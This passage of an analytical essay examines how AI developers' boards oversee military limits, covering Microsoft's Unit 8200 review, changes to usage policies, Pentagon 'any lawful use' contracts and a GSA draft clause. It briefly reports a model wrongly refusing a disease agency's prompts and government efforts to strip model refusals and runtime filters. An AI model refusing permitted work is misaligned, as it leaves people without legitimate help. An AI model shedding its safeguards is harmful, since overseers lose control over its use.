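In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that its first review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms of service. For the review, the company had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm. But it acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

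On August 6 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets published a much more specific allegation, that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the National Security Agency, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate, customized area of Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, one of the joint articles, drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence. According to the documents, Microsoft was holding 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equal to roughly 200 million hours of audio, though the reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza.

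The reporters also traced the project to a meeting in late 2021 between Nadella and the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel. According to leaked records, Nadella called the partnership critical. Microsoft replied that he attended for only ten minutes, that the work was about cybersecurity, and that the company had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

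Nine days later Microsoft opened a second review, run by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. A group of current and former employees called it a "stalling tactic", The Spokesman-Review reported. But within six weeks Microsoft had disabled a set of services to a unit in the ministry, Smith told employees on September 25 in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*.

Microsoft's privacy commitments to customers barred the reviewers from opening the unit's files. Smith said they looked instead at the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. Such records can show how much storage a customer uses, where it is and which AI services the customer buys. Emails between engineers and the customer may also show what the storage is for. The reviewers found evidence about the ministry's storage in the Netherlands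 and its use of AI services that supported parts of the Guardian's story. They could not establish what the recordings contained or whether anyone had used them to choose targets.

Microsoft then disabled "specified" subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but left its cybersecurity work in place. In May 2026 EFF, a digital rights group, complained that the company had still not explained exactly which services it had suspended.

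Microsoft has also described its findings in different ways. Smith stopped short of saying in his message that the ministry had broken the rules. A month later, Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025) told stockholders that some of the ministry's use had "violated our terms of service". The company's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (2026), returned to the softer wording. Directors should want to know which version the company's lawyers would defend.

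According to the proxy statement, Covington had also carried out the outside part of the first review, which found no violation. The firm reached a different result a few months later, probably because the question was different. In the spring, the reviewers were investigating broad claims that Microsoft's technology had harmed people. In August, they had a specific unit, a type of data and the country where the servers were located.

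Another possible explanation is that people in Israel knew more than headquarters did. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at the Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to be told what the data was, but could easily guess once the unit asked for more storage for audio files. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that the subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026 after Microsoft's global management investigated the subsidiary's work with the ministry. Investigators had asked whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). Microsoft's final report does not mention the departures.

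The report promises stricter reviews before national security contracts, and new reviews when a war or other event changes the risk. Microsoft will also examine how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. In November 2025 it had already opened an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns about how customers use its technology, according to its *Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)* (2025).

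A Microsoft board committee made up entirely of independent directors oversees national security, human rights, responsible AI and misuse of the company's services. Neither Smith's messages nor the final report mentions the committee or the board, so the public does not know whether the directors had heard of Unit 8200 before August 2025, whether they questioned the first review, or whether they approved the suspension. Smith is not a director, despite his title of vice chair. The board's only visible act was to oppose a stockholder proposal for a report on how well the company detects misuse. About 26 percent of votes supported the proposal.

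### How the problems came to light

Employees and journalists made all four disputes public. Managers already knew about the sales that employees objected to, Maven at Google and the headsets at Microsoft. The Unit 8200 case was the only one involving an alleged breach of the seller's rules that headquarters said it had not known about. It became public because people in two organizations talked to reporters. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that some of its sources were outside Microsoft and had information the company could not get.

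A hotline for employees is therefore only a partial remedy. It would not have covered the Israeli intelligence officers, and it may not work for employees with foreign security clearances. The Intercept reported that Google's plans for Nimbus included a team of Israeli employees with clearances who would receive information from the government that they could not share with Google. Someone on that team could know that a customer was breaking the rules and be unable to tell the company.

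Internal reviews were better at predicting problems before a contract than at detecting them afterward. Google's staff and consultants identified the main risks of Nimbus before the company signed, when it could still have declined the contract. Microsoft's first review came after years of work with the ministry and missed what its second review found. A board should probably ask for the assessment before the contract is signed, along with the names of the people who disagreed with the assessment.

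There is no public evidence that a board acted before management did in any of the four cases. Managers decided to leave Maven, keep the headset contract, sign Nimbus and suspend Unit 8200's services. The sample is small, and it is skewed because board minutes are private and a sale that directors quietly stopped before signing would have drawn no protest or news coverage. Still, these were among the most public disputes of their kind, and a company with a forceful board would have had good reason to mention it.

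### Does leaving move the work to less careful suppliers?

During the Maven dispute, Brin told employees that it would be better for peace if armed forces worked with international companies like Google and not only with nationalistic defense contractors, the New York Times reported. Others argued that if the most careful companies refused, the Pentagon would buy from less careful ones.

Maven continued after Google left. Palantir took over much of the work, and in 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon raised that limit to about $1.3 billion a year later. NATO has also bought a version of the system. Google returned to large Pentagon contracts within a few years of leaving Maven.

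Maven might not have developed differently if Google had stayed. The Pentagon wanted a targeting system, and Google would have needed a contractual right to limit one. Google also let its contract run out, which gave the Pentagon nine months to find a replacement. Leaving distanced the company from the work, which may be all that a single supplier can achieve.

The Unit 8200 case further supports the argument. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Israeli officials said the unit had backed up its data before the cutoff and lost no operational capability. They had an obvious reason to play down the damage. But sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, and The Decoder reports that the ministry's technology units have since shifted much of their work to Amazon and Google. Both companies supply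 Israel under Nimbus, whose terms make it difficult for them to cancel on their own, The Jerusalem Post noted. An Israeli finance ministry lawyer said no when asked whether a Nimbus supplier could ever cut off service. If the recordings did go to Amazon, they went to a supplier with less power than Microsoft to object, whatever its managers think about surveillance.

Berger warns that if companies often cut off security agencies, the agencies may avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) recommends that armed forces design their systems to let them replace one company's model with another's and keep control of the rules themselves. Either response would make a supplier's threat to leave less effective in later disputes.

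A careful supplier that keeps a contract can restrain the customer only if the contract gives it information about what the customer does and the right to stop service. Google kept the Nimbus contract, but its staff had predicted that the company would see little of what the customer did and could do little about it. Microsoft could act in 2025 because it ran the servers and had kept the right to switch them off.

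## Usage policies: how military limits are written and who can change them

A director who reads only a developer's public usage policy may miss the rules for the Pentagon's use, which are often in a separate document.

### The parts of a usage policy

Most of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version effective November 12, 2026, is a list of prohibited uses. Customers may not use Claude to design weapons, to write software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", or to put weapons on drones. They also may not use it to track people without consent, live or through data collected earlier, and the policy names battlefield management as an example of such tracking.

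Rules like these, read literally, would forbid what US Central Command reportedly did with Claude in Iran. But the policy also lets Anthropic sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt its restrictions to an agency's mission and legal powers if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contract's restrictions and safeguards are adequate. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June of that year, has the same clause. Neither version identifies who at the company makes this judgment or requires Anthropic to publish the agreed terms.

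A waiver is narrower than an exception and lets one customer do something that the rules or the software would normally stop. For instance, Anthropic invites security researchers and life scientists to apply for access with adjusted safeguards, and it can authorize a tester to try to break the model's restrictions. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit national security and intelligence uses "without our review and approval", so every such customer needs permission. "Our" could refer to a sales manager or to the board. A company can also waive a rule by noticing a violation and doing nothing.

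Anthropic's Safeguards Team enforces the company's usage policies. It monitors commercial use and may warn a customer, slow its access or cut it off. The team can do none of this on a classified network, where the company can only ask questions. Anthropic's terms for US government customers who buy through the reseller Carahsoft do require them to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their use.

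Usage policies are easy to amend. Older commercial terms from Anthropic make the policy part of each customer's contract and let the company update it. Managers can therefore change what thousands of customers may do, and what the company publicly stands for, by posting a new version.

### How the military limits have changed

Google's AI principles of June 2018 governed its own conduct, whereas a usage policy binds customers. Chief executive Sundar Pichai announced them just after the company confirmed it would leave Project Maven, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. Google said it would not design or deploy weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", but did not list the norms.

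Even this ban had a large gap, because the principal purpose of a general-purpose model is not to injure anyone. Google could probably have sold one to the Pentagon and argued only about particular uses. In the same document, Google promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training and recruitment.

In February 2025 Google removed the list. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, explained why in a blog post, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). The post, Google's *Responsible AI*, cites the spread of AI and a global competition for AI leadership, and calls on companies and democracies to create AI that "supports national security". Google now assesses whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh potential risks". The 2018 principles applied a similar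 test to risky technology in general, but their entries on weapons and surveillance made no exception for work whose benefits outweighed its risks. A manager who wants to sell a targeting system can now argue that it is worth the risk, whereas before 2025 the manager had to argue that it was not a weapon.

OpenAI changed its usage policy without announcing it. Until January 10, 2024, the policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) disclosed that OpenAI had removed the second phrase. The policy still banned harming yourself or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example.

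An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted by Verdict, said the company was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the old rule left it unclear whether such work was allowed. That is plausible, but a one-line exception for defensive cybersecurity would have removed the ambiguity. OpenAI also said the new policy would be easier to remember and apply. But the new rule was less clear than the old one about whether military use was allowed, the point that mattered most to a defense customer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems*, spokesperson Niko Felix would not comment on whether the ban on harming others generally excluded military use.

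Anthropic and Meta left their public bans in place and made exceptions for the government. In June 2024, Anthropic said in *Expanding access to Claude for government* that selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were fighting human trafficking, finding covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity. The bans on weapons, censorship, disinformation and "malicious cyber operations" still applied to those agencies.

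Meta's policy for its Llama models prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced an exception for US defense and intelligence agencies and their contractors. Meta could do little to enforce the ban on everyone else, because anyone can download the models. Researchers linked to the Chinese military had already adapted one of them.

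Anthropic's later changes show how far an exception can diverge from the public policy. In September 2025 the company added a section to the public policy on attacks against computers and networks, according to its *Usage Policy update* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed offensive cyber operations. This would have surprised directors who had read only the 2024 announcement, although a lawyer might argue that an authorized military operation was never "malicious" and that nothing had changed.

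| Change | Earlier rule | New rule | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2018 | No single public list of banned uses | No technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is injury; no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Pichai |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | No use to harm yourself or others, such as developing or using weapons | Nobody; spokespeople answered press questions |
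| Anthropic, June 2024 | General policy, with power to make exceptions | Selected agencies may analyze foreign intelligence | The company, in an unsigned post |
| Meta, November 2024 | No "military, warfare" or "espionage" | Same rule, with an exception for US agencies and their contractors | Clegg |
| Google, February 2025 | The 2018 list | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" | Manyika and Hassabis |
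| OpenAI, October 2025 | Partly separate rules for different products | One policy for all products; no automated high-stakes national security decisions "without human review" | The company, in a changelog |
| Anthropic, by January 2026 | Pentagon suppliers could not use Claude for "malicious cyber operations" | Offensive cyber operations allowed; mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare still banned | Nobody; the terms appear in court records |
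| Anthropic, October 2026 | The 2025 public policy | More examples on weapons and surveillance; controls on physical actions by AI | The company, in an unsigned post |

None of the four companies is known to have disclosed a board vote on any of these changes or named the person who gave final approval. Who announced a change is only a clue to who approved it. Pichai is an Alphabet director, but Manyika, Hassabis and Clegg were not directors of their companies. The lack of disclosure is also weak evidence that the boards were not involved, since companies rarely publish board votes unless the law requires it.

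Directors should be wary when a company describes a policy change as a clarification, because it may also change which uses are allowed. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest changes that way, and OpenAI gave the same reason in 2024. Since June 2024, Anthropic's public rules have become stricter in some areas and looser in others. The ban on tracking people now expressly covers the analysis of data collected earlier, which is how much modern surveillance works. But the 2024 policy prohibited every official law enforcement use except a few it listed, such as office work and the search for missing persons, while the current policy lists the law enforcement uses it prohibits. A use on neither list was therefore banned before and is probably allowed now. A board that wants to catch such changes should ask for the old and new texts side by side.

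### Safety frameworks and the board

Boards have a more formal role in frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' plans for managing catastrophic risks from their models. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust that elects some of the directors.

A framework covers different questions from a usage policy. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, the company's framework sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons production, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must have the specified security and safeguards in place. These categories don't cover whether an army may use the model to choose targets, so a board can approve the framework without discussing a military customer.

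A usage policy can be linked to a company's safety framework. Anthropic's 2024 exception for intelligence agencies, for example, applied only to models at "AI Safety Level 2" in its framework. A link like this forces someone to reconsider the exception when a more capable model arrives, but that person may not be a director.

The law also treats safety frameworks and usage policies differently. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The paper adds that what counts as a violation is still unclear. No comparable statute punishes a developer for departing from its usage policy. Since Delaware's oversight duty applies mainly to breaches of law, a warning that the company is violating its framework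 is more likely to count as a red flag than a warning about military misuse.

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed the frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recorded quotations and reasons for each score. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the group's best practice on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

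Companies lagged furthest behind the best of their peers on governance. The median score was 20 percent, while a company that matched the leader on every criterion would have scored 75. Only three of the twelve companies had oversight by a board-level risk committee. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a position similar to a dedicated executive risk officer. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that phrases like "may consider" left important decisions to the company's discretion. Anthropic's usage policy also leaves decisions to the company's discretion with the phrase "in Anthropic's judgment."

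These scores measure what companies have written down, so they may understate what boards do. A committee can oversee AI risk without appearing in the framework. Microsoft's board, for example, has a committee whose work covers responsible AI and national security. A score of 100 percent represents an ideal borrowed from much older industries, so 34 percent is not a failing grade. The finding on committees is still discouraging. Developers have made their most formal promises about catastrophic risk, and most had not included a board risk committee in them. Military exceptions, which involve no such public plan, probably get less attention from directors.

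### Models trained under different rules

A usage policy is weakest where the developer cannot watch the customer. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* criticizes other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. OpenAI was defending its own deal at the time, but the criticism is fair. Training has an advantage here because a model trained to refuse certain requests still tends to refuse them on a classified network, although users may find ways around this.

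The government's model may not have the same training as the public's. In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution", which describes the values and behavior it wants Claude to have and which it uses in training. The constitution covers "mainline, general-access Claude models", while some specialized models "don't fully fit this constitution" (quoted in Abiri, 2026, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*). Anthropic told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution".

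Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. But Abiri, a law professor, concludes that the constitution does not govern the models the military uses, and that perhaps no published rules do.

His conclusion goes somewhat beyond Anthropic's words. A model that does not "fully fit" a document might still follow most of it, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that some of the commercial model's protections also exist on Claude Gov. Still, there is evidence that the two models differ in practice. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had some prompts refused because it was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Refusing the agency's questions about disease was plainly a mistake, and a specialized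 model can be the right remedy. But the public cannot tell which other refusals Anthropic removed along with the mistaken ones.

A board can examine the limits on a government model because the developer trains it in-house before any secret mission begins. Directors could ask how the model's rules differ from the public ones, who approved each difference, and how the model behaves in tests on the uses that the company still prohibits. They can get most of the answers without access to classified operations. This may be their best opportunity to check a military limit for themselves.

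### Should the board approve military exceptions?

Anthropic's account of its dispute with the Pentagon is a good argument for a board vote on exceptions to its military limits. The company told the court that giving up its last two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Anthropic's directors must by law weigh that purpose, so if an exception could erode it, they should decide whether to grant the exception.

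A vote would also help the company's negotiators. An executive under pressure from an under secretary could reply that the board has to approve the change, which is harder to dismiss than a personal objection. Requiring a vote risks delay, particularly with a three-day deadline, but directors can settle in advance how far managers may go. Voting would also give directors some legal protection, because the business judgment rule covers a deliberate decision to do nothing but not a failure to consider the question.

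On the other side, managers usually know more than directors. Amodei told the Pentagon in January 2026 that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Engineers understand those far better than part-time directors do. An exception may also serve a mission that directors without clearances cannot be told about. And many requests are small and urgent, like the one to fix the refusals of the disease agency's prompts, which Anthropic worked on with the government and outside partners. If a board had to vote on every such request, its directors would soon be approving them without reading them.

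Some company lawyers might add privately that directors who never saw an exception cannot be asked why they approved it. That is a real incentive to keep directors out of decisions about exceptions, but it is a bad reason to do so.

A board vote would do little to satisfy critics who think no company should make these choices. Abiri argues that the use of AI to pick bombing targets is a question for legislatures, treaties and the public, and should not depend on the courage of one chief executive. OpenAI acknowledges in its principles for national security partnerships that it "is not elected". Moving the decision from one executive to a small group of directors, who are also unelected, does not make it democratic, though it does make it harder for one person to give way or hold out alone.

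The board should probably approve the removal of any published military limit, along with any exception that covers the use of force, offensive cyber operations or domestic surveillance. Managers could grant other exceptions and report each one to the directors. Under that rule, OpenAI's deletion in 2024, Meta's exception, Google's revision in 2025 and Anthropic's permission for offensive cyber operations would have needed a board vote. The 2024 exception for foreign intelligence analysis would have needed only a report, and the disease agency would not have had to wait for a board meeting.

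## Government contracts and the "any lawful use" clause

A government customer has to obey a developer's usage policy only if a contract makes the policy binding. Since January 2026 the Pentagon has wanted contracts that let it use models for any lawful purpose, even one the developer's policy prohibits.

### Hegseth's order

Hegseth set out that goal in the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a six-page memorandum to senior leaders dated January 9. Most of it is about speed. He wanted the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.) He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the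 under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until about July 8, to add standard "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services.

That standard language does not appear to be public. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, noted after the memorandum came out that the Pentagon had not yet released the language. The department sent its contracting officials new guidance on buying AI in October, but that guidance was meant to support President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

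Two other orders in the memorandum could weaken a developer's contract that forbids only what Pentagon policy forbids, even if no one amends the contract. Hegseth told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memorandum. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

### How a contract changes a usage policy

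A contract can override the developer's usage policy through an order-of-precedence clause, which ranks the documents in case they conflict. If the signed agreement ranks above the developer's standard terms, a right to use the model for all lawful purposes overrides any ban on lawful uses in the policy.

A contract can instead incorporate the usage policy, as Anthropic's older commercial terms do, so that a customer who breaks the policy also breaks the contract. The board should then check which version of the policy applies. Those older terms let Anthropic update the policy, but a large customer will usually want the version in force on the day of signing, or no policy at all.

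The contract can also narrow the policy by keeping only a few of its bans and adding exceptions to them. Anthropic did this in its policy for the Pentagon's suppliers, and OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon has a similar effect.

If a contract doesn't mention the developer's usage policy, the developer and the agency may disagree about whether the policy applies. The developer would argue that it applies to everyone who uses the product. The agency would reply that it agreed only to what it signed, and would probably have the stronger argument.

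Directors also need to know what kind of contract their company has. The Pentagon's frontier AI awards to OpenAI and Anthropic are "other transaction" agreements. Poulson writes in his newsletter that these fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rules for ordinary federal purchases. The two sides can therefore negotiate terms that the regulation would otherwise set, including which document prevails in a conflict and the right to stop work. These agreements are also exempt from disclosure on the government's public spending website, so a director can't easily look up what terms a competitor accepted.

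### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on February 27, published some of the wording the next day and announced an amendment on March 2. The full contract is still secret. The company has three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens.

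The agreement opens with a general permission, followed by specific limits. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The last phrase might add a real limit, but the published clauses neither define the protocols nor identify who sets them.

| Limit | Does it add to existing rules? | If the law or policy changes |
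|---|---|---|
| The system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No | The limit changes with the rule |
| It will not take over other high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for a human | No | The limit changes with the rule |
| AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must pass rigorous testing first, under a Pentagon directive dated January 25, 2023 | Slightly: an internal rule becomes a promise to OpenAI | The testing requirement probably survives, because the clause gives the directive's date |
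| Intelligence work with private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, an executive order and Pentagon directives | No | The limit probably changes with the rule |
| No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information | Little, if anything | The limit probably changes with the rule |
| No domestic law enforcement, except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other law permit | No | The limit changes with the law |
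| March 2 amendment: no intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased personal data | Yes, for purchased data | The ban on using purchased data probably survives, but the wording leaves room for dispute |

OpenAI's weapons limit is weaker than it looks because it applies only where some rule requires "human control". Directive 3000.09, cited in the next clause, instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive allows the Pentagon to build autonomous weapons, although senior officials must review many of them first. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, so OpenAI's limit does not apply to it.

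The surveillance clauses cite the main American intelligence laws. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches. The National Security Act of 1947 set up the modern intelligence system, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) regulates surveillance to gather foreign intelligence, particularly inside the United States. Executive Order 12333 covers much of the collection abroad. The Pentagon already had to obey all of these before its contract with OpenAI. The contract also keeps the existing exceptions to the Posse Comitatus Act, which generally bars the military from civilian law enforcement.

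OpenAI argues that citing these laws matters because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to meet today's standards even if the rules became looser. The published clauses don't clearly support this, because they give a version date only for Directive 3000.09. The years 1947 and 1978 are just part of the statutes' usual names, and Congress has amended both statutes many times. In 2008, for instance, it amended FISA to let the government collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants, and a lawyer who cites FISA today normally means the amended law. A president can rewrite the executive order without Congress. The secret part of the contract may contain a sentence that keeps the current versions of all these rules in force for this contract. If it does, OpenAI could settle the question by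 publishing that sentence.

The March 2 amendment is the strongest part of the contract. Its first sentence bans intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", which covers citizens and permanent residents but not, for example, tourists. The Pentagon accepts in the second sentence that the ban rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data it buys. Agencies can often buy from data brokers what they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company, so the contract probably forbids something the law allows. Because the Pentagon accepted this reading, it would have trouble arguing for a narrower one later.

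The amendment still has gaps. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave out Americans whose messages are collected during surveillance of a foreigner. The first sentence also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that the ban covers only surveillance that is already illegal. That reading is weak because it would give the second sentence, which mentions purchased data, little effect. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that defense intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. That assurance is not in the contract language OpenAI published.

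### Does the agreement protect OpenAI's limits?

OpenAI's main defense is that the contract is one of several safeguards. The company runs the model in the cloud with its own safety software, and employees with security clearances stay involved. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) reports that Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote that technical controls are often more reliable than contract clauses. By Mulligan's account, the Pentagon told OpenAI to build the model however it wanted and let it refuse whatever it wanted, so long as OpenAI did not try to govern military operations through a usage policy. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, similarly told employees on the day of the deal that the government would not force OpenAI to make the model do a task it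 had refused.

This is a reasonable division of labor. The Pentagon avoids having a supplier's lawyers second-guess its commanders, and OpenAI keeps control of its product. It also means the limits are only as effective as the technical controls.

Documents released since then complicate Mulligan's account. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract amendment that predates the classified deal and would have had OpenAI test and refine national security models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, retracted the confirmation within hours, and later said it was not final. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording and OpenAI refused it. The Pentagon says the phrase is in no active contract with the company. Both denials are specific, so the signed contract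 probably doesn't contain the phrase. But if OpenAI is right, the Pentagon had asked for a model that refused less, perhaps only weeks before the deal Mulligan was defending. She may have been describing only the later talks. The February 27 agreement has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all of the section's text.

Critics object first to the words "all lawful purposes". Anthropic had asked for bans on certain uses even where they were legal, whereas OpenAI mostly accepted the law as the limit. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, wrote that every bad intelligence scandal of the past 30 years had a legal memo saying it complied with the authorities OpenAI cites. His objection would still apply if the contract locked in current law, because government lawyers could later interpret the same text more permissively. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead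 OpenAI's geopolitics team, told The Verge that words like "unconstrained" fall short of a complete prohibition and give leaders room to maneuver.

According to Glover, an unnamed source also told The Verge that keeping the model in the cloud doesn't protect the limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons very well. Mass surveillance needs so much data that an agency would run it in the cloud anyway. An agency can also find, track and analyze a target in the cloud, even if the drone that fires carries no OpenAI software. OpenAI answers that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself, but that addresses only the last step, firing.

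The critics are mostly right about the contract's wording. On weapons, it gives OpenAI little beyond what the Pentagon's own policy already provided. On surveillance, the critics had a strong case until the March amendment answered part of it. Their argument is weaker if they treat the wording as the only protection.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and consumer hardware work, resigned on March 7. She expressed deep respect for Altman and the team but objected partly to the process, saying that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Altman himself called the deal "definitely rushed", as The Intercept reported, and admitted that the announcement looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He had told staff on a Friday afternoon that an agreement might be coming, and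 announced it a few hours later. In the days that followed, ChatGPT's uninstall rate rose by nearly 300 percent. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its update mentions the board. If directors had asked for another week, they might have gotten the March wording before the backlash rather than after it.

### Other developers' classified agreements

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with eight companies. AI Today's *DOD expands classified AI work with eight companies, excluding Anthropic* lists OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and the startup Reflection. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company, but there is no public sign that the others got or wanted them.

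Less is known about xAI's terms than about Google's, which reportedly deny Google a veto over lawful government decisions. Hegseth announced at SpaceX, xAI's owner, that the Pentagon planned to put Grok on its classified and unclassified networks, according to Annett and Giordano, but no limits on Grok's use have become public. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the classified-network papers for xAI and Google. OpenAI's February agreement has a section on "System Oversight" that the other two companies' earlier contract papers lack. The government blacked out that section too, so the difference may mean very little.

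The usage terms for Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection are not public. Microsoft and Amazon also host other companies' models as well as making their own. If a cloud company promises the Pentagon any lawful use of everything on its service, it may promise more than a developer's policy allows. A developer's board should therefore ask about the contracts of the companies that host its models, as well as the developer's own.

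In October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the new deals appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models. Having eight suppliers also makes it easier for the Pentagon to drop one that insists on limits. But Toh and Mullins thought it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude, and cited reports that the military was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. If Claude is that hard to replace, a developer with an unusually good model can bargain for more than the standard terms.

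### The civilian procurement rules

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other federal agencies can order from, tried to add a similar right to civilian contracts. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause from March, would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The clause would have overridden the policies of both the seller and the system's developer, and made the seller responsible for a developer that hadn't signed the contract.

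The draft would also have barred a system from refusing a request because of a company's "discretionary policies". Companies would not have had to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) pointed out that the rule would affect filters and other guardrails that work while the model is running. A developer could probably have kept a refusal trained into the model, but might have had to remove a separate filter that blocked the same request. The agency and the seller could still have agreed to change the license for a particular order, though a small seller would have had little power to insist on a change.

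Industry strongly opposed GSA's draft AI procurement clause, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expressed "grave concerns" in its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026). On June 17, GSA published a new draft without the any-lawful-purpose license, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). The law firm Venable (2026) noted that the license in the new draft was still irrevocable but covered only the work described in the contract or order. The license was also limited to the model's commercially available features, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

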